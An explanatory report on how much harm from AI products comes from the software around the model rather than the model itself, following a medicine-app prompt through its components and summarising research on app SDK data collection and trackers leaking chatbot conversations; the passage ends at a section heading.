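# How much AI harm comes from the software around the model, and what evaluations should test

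## What surrounds the model in an AI product

An AI product, such as a chatbot app, consists of a model and the software around it. The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The application wrapper, or wrapper, is everything between the model and the user, including the app on the phone, the analytics code inside it, the servers that store chats, and the connections to email or files. When an AI product hurts someone, either the model or the wrapper may be the cause.

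Courts and regulators already have to decide whether a harm comes from the model or from the software around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat app, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the app had drawn the obscene output from the model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the model behind it. The ban ended after OpenAI added disclosures to the service around the model, though the model itself may still contain the disputed data.

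Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no consistent distinction between an "AI model" and an "AI system". They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system as one or more models plus an interface and whatever else connects the models to the world. Under this definition, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot and any database the chatbot searches belong to the system, not the model, because neither consists of trained parameters. The European Commission interprets the EU's AI Act similarly and counts an interface as a component of the system. The wrapper is everything in the system except the model.

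### One prompt, from the phone to the model and back

Suppose Ana uses an app that answers questions about medicines. A small company makes the app and pays a large one to use its model. Ana types, "Is ibuprofen safe for my back? I take lithium." Doctors prescribe lithium mostly for bipolar disorder, so she has disclosed a probable psychiatric diagnosis.

The client, the part of the wrapper that runs on the user's device, handles her words first. Here it is a phone app, but in other products it is a web page or a browser extension. It can read everything she types, including drafts she deletes before sending, and anything else she has given it permission to read, such as her location. The small company controls the client but did not write all of its code.

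Much of the code in a phone app comes from other companies as software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made packages that show advertisements, count users or report crashes. On Android, an SDK normally runs with the same permissions as the app that contains it and can access the app's memory and storage, according to Google's *SDK Runtime overview*. Google adds that developers may not fully know what an SDK does or which data it accesses. The company responsible for the app may therefore be unable to tell Ana where her message went.

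Telemetry is the data about use, errors and users that a product automatically sends to its maker or to other companies. A tracker is third-party code that collects such data for analytics or advertising. Session replay collects the most. It records the content of a page and the user's actions so that someone can play the visit back, and on a chatbot page the content is the conversation. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a study of the network traffic of 20 chatbot websites, also found that some chatbots put words from the prompt into the page title and most give each chat its own web address. Common advertising and analytics tags collect titles and addresses by default, so a company can leak a conversation without anyone having decided to share it.

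Ana's message then travels to the back end, the servers and databases that store accounts and chats and pass prompts to the model. The back end can link the message to her name, her email address and everything she asked before. The small company controls it, often on computers rented from a cloud firm. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, lists what can go wrong on servers that process prompts. Unauthorised staff or intruders may read the logs, the company may keep them indefinitely, or an outside supplier may expose them. Any web service that stores private messages runs the same risks.

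Before the message reaches the model, the scaffold adds to it. The scaffold is the part of the wrapper that uses instructions, memory, retrieval and tools to determine what text the model receives and what actions its output can trigger. Jazlan and colleagues describe how a product usually combines the user's prompt with its own instructions, the chat so far and memories, some of which the user asked it to keep and some of which it inferred from past chats. A product with retrieval also searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds. The model receives all of this as a single input. Ana typed nine words, but the model may receive several thousand, most of which she has never seen.

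The bundle goes to the model provider, the company that runs the model on its servers. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) points out that hosted models receive prompts verbatim, so the provider can read them. The provider may also log the prompt and the answer, the EDPB notes, and may later add them to training data. A company can avoid sending the bundle to the original provider by downloading an open model and running it on machines it chooses, but the company is then responsible for hosting and security.

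The model has access to less information than any other component on the route. It receives the bundle and computes an output. Sun and colleagues observe that the intermediate values do not persist after the computation. The weights usually stay fixed once a model is in service. If Ana's message turns up somewhere next month, it almost certainly came from a log, a database or a tracker, unless the provider has trained a newer model on its logs in the meantime.

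An integration lets the product read from or act on another service. Ana's app, for example, can search a pharmacy's stock and write reminders into her calendar. The model produces text that requests a search, and the scaffold carries it out. Sun and colleagues write, "The capacity to act resides in the system, not in the model." The pharmacy runs its own service and can read any query it receives. The EDPB warns that such outside services may log or track queries without the user's consent. Agents, which are products that use tools to pursue a task through many steps, often need far wider access, including to email, browsing history or bank accounts.

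The answer returns through the same components. The back end stores it, the client displays it, and any session replay code in the app records it alongside the question.

No single company is responsible for Ana's data at every step. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) documents how model providers limit their privacy policies to their own services. Anthropic's policy, for example, does not apply where the company only processes data for someone else's app that runs on its model, Claude. Ana could read the model provider's whole policy and learn nothing about what the app on her phone does.

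### Exposure and harm

Exposure means that data reaches, or is accessible to, someone the user did not intend, as when a tracker sends Ana's message to an advertising firm. Harm is actual damage to a person or organisation. If an insurer buys the data and refuses to cover Ana because of it, she has been harmed. Most exposures probably never lead to harm, and those that do are hard to trace, because a recording of network traffic doesn't show what happens to data after it reaches the recipient's servers. Jazlan and colleagues, for example, measured exposure, and their method could not have detected harm. Harm can also occur without exposure, as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a conversation that stays private.

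The definition of exposure is somewhat imprecise because it depends on what the user intended. Someone who opens ChatGPT expects OpenAI to receive the prompt, but Ana may never have heard of the company whose model answers her.

Models can cause privacy harm on their own. The Council of Europe's *Expert Report on Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models* describes a German journalist whom a chatbot blamed for crimes he had covered, because his name appeared alongside them in so many articles. The report classes such invented facts as a model-level risk, along with the memorisation and repetition of personal data. Its system-level risks include lasting profiles built up by memory features and data that moves between applications.

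Research has paid more attention to the model than to the software around it. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) criticizes the "narrow focus on training data extraction" in earlier work and asks researchers to study the whole chain, including the third-party software that passes prompts along. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that a privacy guarantee for the model's parameters is not enough while the prompt logs, cache, memory or document store remains exposed.

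### Two tests for assigning a cause

Two thought experiments, the model swap and the wrapper swap, help sort harms by cause. The model swap changes the model and keeps the wrapper, while the wrapper swap does the reverse. If a swap would have prevented the harm, the part that was changed is among its causes. Lawyers reason in much the same way when they ask whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's act.

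Ana's story could end badly in several ways.

In one ending, an advertising SDK copies her message, a data broker sells it, and an insurer refuses her a policy. Swapping the wrapper for one without that SDK would have prevented this harm, but swapping the model would not, because the SDK copied the message before any model ran.

In another, the model receives her full message and wrongly answers that ibuprofen is fine. Ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to a toxic level, and after taking it for a week, Ana ends up in hospital. This harm passes only the model swap, because a more accurate model would have warned her, while another ordinary chat app around the same model would have delivered the same wrong answer.

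In a variant of this case, Ana mentioned the lithium three weeks ago and today asks only about ibuprofen. The scaffold has dropped the old messages to save space, and the model answers yes without checking what else she takes. A more careful model would have checked, and a scaffold that kept a list of her medicines would have supplied the missing fact. Replacing either part would have prevented the harm, so the harm passes both tests, and it makes little sense to argue over which part was really responsible. Any calculation of causal shares needs a rule for dividing this overlap between the model and the scaffold.

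A weakness of these tests is that their results depend on the choice of replacement. In the second ending, a wrapper that checked every answer against a database of drug interactions would have caught the error, so that harm would pass both tests too. Every harm would pass the wrapper swap if the replacement could be a wrapper that never displays an answer or sends any data, because that wrapper would prevent them all. The replacement should therefore be an ordinary product of the same kind that does the same job. People will disagree about what counts as ordinary, and the standard will rise as safeguards become more common.

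A harm can also fail both tests. Suppose the model wrongly treats the two drugs as compatible, and the app retrieves an outdated leaflet with the same mistake. A better model might still follow the leaflet, and the old model would still be wrong without it. Tests that change one thing at a time miss both faults when either is enough to cause the harm.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine the same model in two clinical products. The first passes a clinician's question, such as one about a drug interaction, straight to the model and returns the reply. The second makes the model collect the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Because the weights are identical, no test of the model alone could tell the two products apart. This is an argument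 rather than an experiment, but it relies on little more than the premise that deployed behaviour depends on the model, the scaffold and the setting together.

### What a usual model evaluation reaches

Most safety and capability evaluations test the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common procedure. Evaluators choose a set of test items, such as multiple-choice questions, format each one as a prompt, send it to the model and score the output automatically, often with a second model as the grader. Normally a script sends the prompts through a programming interface (API), with no app in between. The inputs are fixed in advance, and the result is a number,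 such as the share of correct answers.

The network advises evaluators to record which company served the model, since different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Even the simplest model test therefore includes a little of the surrounding software, though it leaves out the rest.

| Component | Who controls it | Its place in a usual model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
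| Client | The product's maker | Absent; a script sends the prompts |
| SDKs, trackers, session replay | Other companies, at the maker's choice | Absent |
| Back end | The product's maker, often on rented servers | Absent |
| Scaffold | The product's maker | The evaluator's own prompt format replaces it |
| Integrations | The owners of the connected services | Absent; tests of agents may simulate them |
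| Model provider's servers | The model provider | In use, but the test does not inspect logs or storage |
| Model | The model provider | The object of the test |

The US standards institute NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and recommends them partly for organisations short of time, expertise or money. NIST has also run a broader pilot, in which both people and scripts held conversations with whole applications (NIST, 2025). The testers still reached the applications through an API. In one task, they tried to get the applications to reveal spoilers for television series, which stood in for private information. This tested whether an application's answers reveal what they should withhold. The design did not cover where the testers' own words went after they typed them.

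In Ana's case, a medical test set with a question on lithium and ibuprofen would probably have caught the model that gave the wrong answer. It might well have missed the forgotten medicine, because a test item usually states every fact the model needs. No set of questions could have caught the insurer's refusal, because the SDK that caused it was never running during the test.

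## How researchers measured data collection by phone apps

When an advertising SDK copies Ana's message, it has to send the copy from her phone over the network, and anyone who controls the phone can observe that traffic. Computer scientists have tested phone apps this way since at least 2010. Their methods examine the client and the SDKs inside it. Most of the apps they studied were ordinary ones, such as games, weather apps and shopping apps, but the methods don't depend on what an app is for, and researchers have since used them on chatbot apps.

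### Following marked data through a running phone

Android asks users whether an app may read their location, but it doesn't show them where the location goes. A weather app needs the location to fetch a forecast, but an advertising SDK in the same app may send it somewhere else. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) introduced a version of Android that labels personal data and tracks the labels to tell such uses apart.

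Taint tracking labels data when an app obtains it. When an app requests the phone's location, for example, Android stores a tag next to the coordinates that marks them as location data. Any copy of the coordinates, or value calculated from them, gets the same tag. A tag can hold up to 32 marks, so a value that combines the coordinates with the phone's serial number carries the marks for both. Files and messages between apps also carry tags. When an app sends tagged data to the network, the system logs the kind of data, the app and the destination.

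The tag stays in place even if the app reformats the data. Four apps in the study sent locations to Flurry, an analytics company, in a binary form that a search for written-out coordinates would have missed.

The team started with 1,100 popular free apps in April 2010 and kept the 358 that could access the internet and at least one of the phone's location, camera and microphone. They picked 30 of these at random and tested each by hand. TaintDroid flagged 105 transmissions. The team judged 37 of them clearly legitimate, such as requests for a map of the user's surroundings, and called the other 68, from 20 apps, potential misuse. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising or analytics servers without consent. Only two of the 15 showed a licence agreement, and neither agreement mentioned the practice. One app sent the phone number and SIM card details right after installation, before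 anyone opened it.

Thirty apps are too few to estimate how common this was across the whole store, but they showed that it happened in well-known apps and that the permission system gave users no indication of it.

An extended version of *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) adds a repeat of the test from September 2012. Ten of the 30 apps had disappeared by then, and two more would not run. Of the 15 apps that had sent locations to advertising or analytics servers, seven were gone and three still sent them. The other five sent none during the repeat test, but the team couldn't tell whether they had stopped altogether.

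The repeat also showed that Astrid, a to-do list app, apparently by accident, sent entries from the user's address book to an analytics company when the user put a contact's name in a task title.

Taint tracking follows data that an app copies or uses in calculations, but it misses information revealed through if-then rules. Suppose an app sends "A" if the user is north of the river and "B" otherwise. The letter reveals roughly where the user is, but it carries no tag because the app never copied a coordinate into it. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow. Developers can use implicit flows to evade detection, and a system that tagged everything a decision might have influenced would produce many false alarms. TaintDroid also could not run apps that included their own native code, which is code compiled directly for the phone's processor. About one in twenty popular apps included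 such code in 2010.

### Intercepting encrypted traffic

In traffic interception, researchers examine the data an app sends rather than what happens inside the app. Encryption makes this data hard to read, and before an app sends anything sensitive, it normally checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. Researchers therefore install their own certificate on the test phone, so that the phone trusts it, and route all traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the app and the server. The proxy decrypts each message, saves a copy, encrypts the message again and passes it on. The researchers then search the copies for details they know, such as the phone's serial number or a test email address.

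Some companies disguise the data before they encrypt it. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues found in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018) that StartApp, an advertising firm, scrambled locations with a simple cipher whose key included the word "encryptionkey". Other companies send a hash, a code calculated from an identifier that hides the original. The same identifier always produces the same hash, so a company can still use it to recognise the phone. Researchers find these hashes by hashing the known identifiers themselves and searching the data for the results.

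Reyes and colleagues used interception to check compliance with COPPA, the US law on collecting personal information online from children under 13. They tested 5,855 free Android apps whose developers had joined Google's programme for family apps and so had promised to obey the law. Because there were too many apps to test by hand, the team used the Monkey, a Google tool that taps and swipes at random. They ran each app for ten minutes on a phone that also logged every use of a permission.

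The random tapping also helped the legal argument, because random taps can't give the verifiable parental consent that COPPA requires before an app collects most kinds of personal information. Any personal information that an app sent during a test was therefore sent without that consent. Among the apps that sent personal data, 87% had at least one version that did so before any interaction.

The team concluded that roughly 57% of the apps were potentially violating COPPA, though the violations varied a lot in seriousness. The team found that 4.8% of the apps sent location or contact details without consent, which it considered clear violations. It also found that 40% sent an identifier or other personal information at least once without standard encryption, and 18.8% sent identifiers to companies whose terms ban their SDKs from children's apps. Some apps fell into more than one of these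 groups.

These counts are minimums because the Monkey doesn't explore apps thoroughly. In a comparison on 401 apps, it missed 39% of the screens and 34% of the network flows that a human tester found. The human missed 9% of the screens and 20% of the flows that the Monkey found. The Monkey also rarely gets past a login screen, so it is poorly suited to testing a chatbot that requires an account and a typed question.

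Certificate pinning can block interception because an app that uses it accepts only certificates its developer chose in advance, and so rejects the researchers' certificate. Reyes and colleagues found only nine services that could evade them this way. Pinning also protects users from criminals who attempt the same kind of interception, so auditors can hardly ask developers to remove it.

### Reading code, and the ways round permissions

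Static analysis examines an app's code without running it. Researchers convert the app file into a readable form and map which functions call which others. They can then start from the function that returns the phone's location and trace the calls back to the code that requests it. The names in that code often identify the SDK it belongs to. A computer can do this for hundreds of thousands of apps without using a phone.

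Static analysis shows what an app's code could do, but some of that code may never run. *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (Reardon, Feal and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes static analysis as an upper bound on an app's behaviour and a test run as a lower bound. The upper bound holds only for code the analyst can read. Developers can obscure their code, and the paper cites research in which around 30% of apps loaded some of their code while running.

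Their own study combined static analysis with interception to find apps that bypass Android's permissions. They ran more than 88,000 apps from the US version of Google's store and looked for any that sent data they had no permission to read. If an app sent the phone's location without the location permission, for example, it must have obtained the location some other way. The team reverse-engineered the code responsible to find out how, then searched the whole collection for the same code.

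| Way round the permission | What it yields | Apps seen using it | Apps containing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the phone's list of devices on the local network | The Wi-Fi router's address, a stand-in for location | 5 | 5 |
| A low-level system call in code from Unity, a game engine | The phone's own network address, a lasting identifier | 42 | 12,408 |
| A file on the memory card, written by one app and read by others | The phone's serial number (IMEI) | 13 | 159 |
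| Location data stored inside photos | Precise location | 1 | Not given |

A router's address can reveal a phone's location because routers seldom move and databases list where they are. SDKs from two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads, used the memory card to share the phone's serial number between apps. If a user let one app read the number, the SDK saved it on the card, where the same SDK in other apps could find it, even if the user had denied those apps permission to read it.

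The two bounds can be far apart. In the Unity row, nearly 300 times as many apps contained the code as used it during a test. Some of the 12,408 apps probably used it at other times, but the study doesn't include a count.

Researchers had already explored whether apps might exchange data through local sockets, which connect programs on the same device. In June 2025, a group from IMDEA Networks, Radboud University and KU Leuven disclosed that Meta and the Russian company Yandex were using such connections on Android. Their apps, including Facebook and Instagram, listened on fixed local ports. When a user visited a website that contained one company's tracker, the tracker passed an identifier from the browser to that company's app through one of these ports. The company could then link the visit to a named account, even if the user had cleared the browser's cookies. The transfer happened entirely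 on the device, so a proxy outside the phone would have missed it. Meta stopped the practice around the time of the disclosure.

### One SDK supplies another

Most of these studies counted apps, but Girish, Reardon and colleagues (2025) started from software development kits (SDKs) in *Your Signal, Their Data*. They identified 52 SDKs that can scan for nearby Wi-Fi networks or Bluetooth devices, or that work closely with SDKs that do, and found them in 9,976 Android apps. Shops and stadiums install small Bluetooth transmitters, called beacons, at known spots, so detecting one reveals the phone's location.

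A laboratory test might never trigger such an SDK, because there are no beacons nearby. The team therefore altered Android on 16 phones to report invented networks and beacons. Some of these had addresses that read the same backwards and forwards, which made them easy to recognise in outgoing data. The team also recorded data as apps passed it to the encryption software, so it did not need its own certificate.

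The researchers report that 86% of the apps collected at least one type of sensitive data. These types range from advertising identifiers to exact coordinates, so it is hard to tell from the figure how serious the typical case is. The sample doesn't represent apps in general, because every app in it contained one of the 52 SDKs. The phones were in the EU, and the SDKs may behave differently where privacy law is weaker.

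SDKs in the same app share its memory, so one SDK can call another and take its data. Static analysis showed that 24 of the scanning SDKs shared locations or scan results with 21 advertising and tracking SDKs outside that group. A developer might add one SDK to guide customers round a shop and another to show advertisements without realising that the first passes data to the second. Checking each SDK separately would not reveal this sharing.

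### Updates change the answer

Each of these results describes particular versions of apps, and developers often release new ones. Ren, Lindorfer and colleagues measured the effect of updates in their 2018 paper, *Bug Fixes, Improvements, ... and Privacy Leaks*. They collected 7,665 versions of 512 popular Android apps, released over eight years, then ran every version on a real phone and intercepted its traffic.

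The team tried to keep everything but the app version constant. They gave each version of an app the same sequence of about 5,000 random taps and swipes. For the 75 apps that required an account, they recorded one login and replayed it. They also repeated the test on ten successive days for 105 versions, and the results for more than 90% of these differed by no more than one type of personal data. Differences between versions therefore mostly reflect changes in the apps rather than chance.

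For 93% of the apps, testing any single version would have missed some type of personal data that another version sent. Privacy got worse over time in 51.1% of apps and better in 26.3%, on a measure that combined what apps sent, how many recipients got it and how it was encrypted. The gap was much smaller when the team ranked versions only by how sensitive the data was, with 43.6% of apps getting worse and 36.4% getting better. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that apps' behaviour changes over time than that it gets worse.

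Some changes were evidently mistakes. Certain versions of the Pinterest app sent users' passwords to another company, and Pinterest fixed the bug after the team reported it. In a documentary film, the same detection software recorded two shopping apps sending a woman's location about every two minutes. Only one version of each app did this.

The study's team could not read the traffic of 11 apps, including Dropbox, Snapchat and Twitter, even with a tool that switches off Android's certificate checks. Old app versions also had to contact the servers running at the time of the study, which may not have responded as they did when those versions were released. The team dropped 15 apps because too many of their requests failed.

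The dependence on servers is a problem for current apps too. Reyes and colleagues point out that many apps use an advertising service that chooses the recipients of user data while the app is running. The recipients can then change without an app update, so an audit from last month may already be wrong.

### What developers declare and what they know

Google and Apple require developers to list the data their apps collect, and the app stores show these lists as labels that users can read before they install an app. Developers fill in the labels themselves, and no automated audit checks them. Researchers can check a label by comparing it with the app's network traffic.

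A 2026 study by Shinkle, Mukherjee and colleagues, *No Privacy for Privates*, measured data collection by apps marketed to people connected with the US military, for whom a leaked location can be dangerous. The researchers found 242 such Android apps and could analyse 223. They used static analysis to list each app's SDKs and permissions, then entered invented names, email addresses and phone numbers and searched the app's traffic for those details. They found that the developers of 40% of the apps collected or shared more data than the label stated.

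The 40% figure is better evidence of careless labelling than of secret trade in data. It includes any app whose developer forgot to declare that it collects email addresses, even if the app sends them only to the developer's own server, where users may well expect them to go. The team saw only 3% of the apps send such personal details to known third-party services.

Shinkle and colleagues also surveyed 103 people with military ties about the practices they had found, because network traffic can't show what users intended. Of the respondents, 83.5% used at least one app that handled data in a way they considered inappropriate.

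The study found code from Huawei, a Chinese company that US regulators classify as a security threat, in twelve of the apps. One was Hots&Cots, which soldiers use to rate the food and housing on their bases. Its developer, a former Army sergeant, did not know about the Huawei code until the researchers told him. It was inside an SDK from another company, OneSignal. He got no reply from OneSignal and moved his notifications to a different supplier. The researchers saw no data go to Huawei.

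Reyes and colleagues had found signs of similar confusion in 2018. Facebook's SDK let developers mark an app as one for children, which was meant to limit how Facebook used the data. Of the 1,280 sampled children's apps that used the SDK, 75 consistently sent the mark, 342 sent a signal that they were not for children, 836 sent nothing and 27 were inconsistent. One developer, Libii, set the mark correctly in one princess game and incorrectly in another. A company trying to cheat would have little reason to mark only one of them correctly, and the researchers suspected that many violations came from misunderstanding the SDKs. But developers earn more from targeted advertising, so they have little incentive to look closely.

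The US government lets approved organisations certify that a children's app complies with COPPA. Reyes and colleagues identified 237 certified apps and found that 24 (10.1%) sent location or contact details without consent, about twice the share in the full sample. Some of the 24 may have qualified for a legal exemption, and 24 is a small number to base a comparison on, but there is no sign that the certified apps were safer.

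Even a developer's sincere account of where an AI product sends prompts is therefore weak evidence, because the developer may be repeating claims from an SDK's documentation or describing an outdated version.

### From a recorded flow to a harm

None of these methods can track data after it leaves the phone. When Ana's app sends her message to the company's back end, a traffic test records one transfer, to the recipient she would expect. If the company's servers then forward the message to an advertising firm, no test on her phone can detect it. A company could improve its test results by moving its trackers from the app to the back end, while sending advertisers just as much data.

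Traffic doesn't reveal the recipient's purpose either. COPPA allows a children's app to share an identifier without consent so an advertiser can limit how often a child sees the same advertisement, but not so the advertiser can build a profile of the child. Both uses produce the same traffic. Reyes and colleagues write that telling them apart would require knowing a company's internal practices, and they do not claim to establish legal liability.

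Most of what is known about the later steps comes from journalists and regulators, and Girish and colleagues collect several examples. Companies have reportedly sold location data that included visits to abortion clinics, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the FBI and the US immigration agency ICE acquired locations gathered by SDKs in phone apps. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against several firms that collected or sold such data, including InMobi, which paid about $1 million in 2016. As Girish and colleagues describe them, none of these cases links data sent by a particular app to harm suffered by a particular person.

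In the version of Ana's story where an insurer refuses her a policy, intercepting the app's traffic could have shown, possibly before she installed it, that the SDK sent messages like hers to the advertising firm. Proving that her message led to the refusal would require records from the data broker and the insurer.

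## Trackers on chatbot websites

Many people use chatbots through a website instead of an app. The client is then a web page, and the browser runs code from several companies to display it. Intercepting traffic is easier than on a phone because the browser's developer tools can record what a page sends.

Two teams examined chatbot websites in 2026, and both found that advertising and analytics companies received parts of conversations. Jazlan and colleagues sent one question to each of 20 popular chatbots. In May, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues held longer sessions on 42 platforms for *Penny for Your Prompts*, which is due to appear at a security conference in 2027.

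### How a tracker picks up a conversation

Companies such as Google and Meta designed their trackers for ordinary websites. On a shoe shop's site, a tracker might collect a page's address and its title, "Men's Running Shoes." The tracking company learns that someone looked at running shoes, which is rarely sensitive information.

A chatbot website usually gives each chat its own page, with its own address and a title generated from the user's prompt. If Ana asked her question on a website, her browser tab might read "Ibuprofen and lithium". Any code running on the page could also read the text of her prompt and the answer. A tracker that works exactly as it does in the shoe shop would therefore collect information about Ana's health.

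Bekos and colleagues recorded which parts of the page various trackers read:

| What the tracker reads | Tracker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The page title | Google Analytics, Meta Pixel and others | Most of the platforms examined |
| The page address | Google Ads | You.com, which puts the whole prompt in the address |
| Visible text and the contents of text boxes | Microsoft Clarity | ZenoChat, Writesonic and QuillBot |
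| The text of whatever the user clicks | Amplitude | Manus, when the user clicks an earlier chat in the sidebar |

Clarity is a session replay service, so it copies much more than a chat's title. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, it took the prompt from the text box before the product had generated a title. Jazlan and colleagues found that Clarity also received readable conversations from Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, including the exact prompt and parts of the answer. It collected the user's name and email address too, because these appeared on the page, for instance in a greeting.

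Support widgets, the small windows for contacting customer service, also expose data. Claude and Mistral used one from Intercom that sent the company the user's name, email address and account identifier when the chat page loaded, even if the user never opened the widget. Most people who load the page aren't asking for help, so a support company doesn't need to know who they are. On Claude and Manus, the widget also sent the page title, which contained a keyword from the prompt.

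Genspark answered the location question with an embedded Google map and put the user's exact words in the map's URL, so Google received the whole prompt. Jazlan and colleagues suggest that Genspark's own server could look up the places and send Google only the coordinates.

Advertising tags, short pieces of code that report visits to an advertising company, often send identifiers along with the page's title or web address. Perplexity sent a hashed email address to Singular, an advertising company, and SeaArt sent one to TikTok. TikTok can use the hash to link a SeaArt user to the same person's visits to other sites that send it hashed email addresses.

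A language model probably writes many of the chat titles, so some of the leaked text may be the model's own output. Swapping the model would still make little difference, because another ordinary model would write a similar title and the tracker would collect that one instead. Changing the wrapper would stop the leak, either by removing the tracker or by giving every page the title "New chat".

### One question to 20 chatbots

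Jazlan and colleagues created a new account on each chatbot and typed "pregnancy test near me", which combines a health matter with an implied request for the user's location. They used Chrome, which didn't block trackers by default, and recorded the traffic until the answer was complete. They decompressed and decoded the data, then searched it for the prompt, its keywords, the chat's title and address, and the user's name and email address, as well as hashes of these details.

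Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared information with at least one outside company. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai. Gemini ran Google Analytics, but the team did not count this as third-party sharing because Google owns both. This makes sense in a study of data passing between companies, but it leaves open what Google's advertising and analytics services do with data from Gemini.

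Fifteen chatbots sent the chat's address or an identifier for the chat to outside companies. An identifier contains none of the conversation, but the recipient could read the chat if its address opens for anyone who has it. Even if it doesn't, the recipient can tell which of its records belong to the same conversation. SeaArt sent identifiers to 12 destinations, including Facebook, TikTok and the Russian company Yandex.

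Only the three chatbots that used Clarity to record readable text sent Clarity whole stretches of conversation, so the figure of 17 is a poor measure of how many chatbots let outsiders read what users write.

The counts may also be too low. Microsoft's Copilot used Clarity too, but sent the data to an address on Copilot's own site. The team found message identifiers in that data but no readable text. ChatGPT's page sent data to its own site, with fields related to two analytics tools, Datadog and Statsig. The team treated both cases as first-party traffic. As with phone apps, a test on the user's device cannot detect whether the company forwards such data from its servers.

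### Longer sessions, and which action causes the leak

Bekos and colleagues chose 25 general-purpose chatbots and 17 tools for education, health or legal help. They created an account on each general-purpose site that required one. They asked about the weather in one chat and asked for a dentist in another, then switched back and forth between the two. They did this by hand from the eastern United States and accepted any cookie requests, so the results don't show what happens to users who refuse tracking or live where privacy law is stricter.

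Of the 42 platforms, 21 sent chat titles to trackers and nine sent verbatim prompts. Thirteen of the 21 and four of the nine were general-purpose chatbots. For each prompt a user submitted, You.com sent Google an average of 92 requests containing it, though the repeated requests presumably gave Google little new information.

A recording of a whole session shows that a title left the browser, but not which user action caused it. To find out, the team used VisibleV8, a modified Chromium browser that logs what the code on a page does, including which parts of the page each script reads and which servers it contacts.

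The team tested nine of the general-purpose chatbots that had leaked titles. In one session, they submitted a prompt and did nothing else. In separate sessions, they opened an earlier chat, deleted a chat, scrolled through an answer or clicked an unrelated button. The prompt-only session is a matched control, meaning that it differs from the session it is compared with only in lacking the suspected cause. If a title leaves the browser when the user opens an earlier chat but not in the control, opening the chat is the likely cause.

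Six of the nine sites leaked a title or prompt as soon as the user submitted the prompt, and all nine did when the user opened an earlier chat. The difference arose mostly because the trackers on QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn sent their first report before the new chat had a title. When the user later opened an existing chat, the trackers recorded a new page view and collected its title.

Scrolling and clicking caused some trackers to send data again, but to the same companies. On Writesonic, deleting a chat sent its title to Google Analytics.

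The browser's log also helps identify the code responsible. If a script read the page title and then sent a request containing that title, the team treated the two events as connected. This method is less direct than taint tracking on Android phones, but it is hard to think of another likely explanation for the title appearing in the request.

The main weakness, which the paper's reviewers also raised, is the small number of sessions. Kimi, ZenoChat, ChatGPT and Manus leaked roughly 12 to 24 times as often when the user had registered with a Gmail address as with another address. But each account type had only one session, so the difference could be a real effect of the account or just variation between sessions. The finding that a platform leaked at all is much more reliable than any count of how often it leaked.

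### When one company gets the chat and the email address

A chat title such as "Ibuprofen and lithium" reveals more if the recipient knows whose chat it is. Bekos and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 leaking general-purpose chatbots also sent trackers the email address the user had registered with. On eight of those 11, a single company received both the email address and the title or prompt.

The link is strongest for Writesonic and You.com, which sent both in the same request. ChatOn, DeepSeek, Manus and ZenoChat sent them separately, but with a shared identifier, such as a cookie, that would let the recipient match them. Kimi and PolyBuzz also sent both to one company, but the team found no shared identifier, so the recipient would have to guess the match from the user's network address or browser characteristics. The link is therefore well supported for six of these eight chatbots.

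Even six may understate how many users the trackers could identify. ChatGPT is not among the eight because Google received the email address while Meta received the title. But Meta may not need an email address, since it can recognise people who are logged in to Facebook by their cookies. The study shows which companies had the means to link a conversation to a name, but not that any of them did so.

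Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta together received more than 70% of the tracker requests from the general-purpose chatbots, so choosing a different chatbot may not help much.

### Health, legal and education tools

People go to a therapy or legal chatbot because they have something sensitive to discuss. Bekos and colleagues asked the health tools about anxiety and medication, the legal tools about immigration status, and the education tools for sources on a sensitive personal topic. They report that eight of the 17 platforms sent the chat's title to a tracker and five sent the verbatim prompt. The eight that sent titles also sent the user's email address to an outside company, and on seven of them the same company received both. AI Lawyer sent Meta and ByteDance the title and the email address in a single request.

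The leaks were unevenly spread across the three fields:

| Field | Tools tested | Tools that leaked a title or prompt | Share of tracker requests carrying a title, prompt or email address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 7 | 5 | About 24% |
| Legal | 4 | 2 | 9% |
| Health | 7 | 1 | 3% |

The rows add up to 18 tools and eight leaks because iAsk appears twice, once as a study tool and once for its companion mode, which offers emotional support. The companion mode is the only health tool on the study's list that leaked. It sent the user's prompt to Google, and it also sent the user's email address unhashed. The team gives "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately" as an example of the health prompts that leaked.

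This is a serious exposure, but one tool out of seven doesn't show that health chatbots leak more than others. In this small sample, they leaked least. In the other rows, too, most of the leaking requests came from a single product. SciSpace, which helps people read research papers, accounted for roughly 80% of those from education tools, and AI Lawyer for nearly all of those from legal tools.

The paper is not entirely clear about what the legal tools leaked. Its text describes prompts about immigration status reaching trackers, but its list of leaks records only titles for AI Lawyer and TheLawGPT. A title could also reveal someone's immigration status, though in less detail than the prompt.

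### Why the two studies report different numbers

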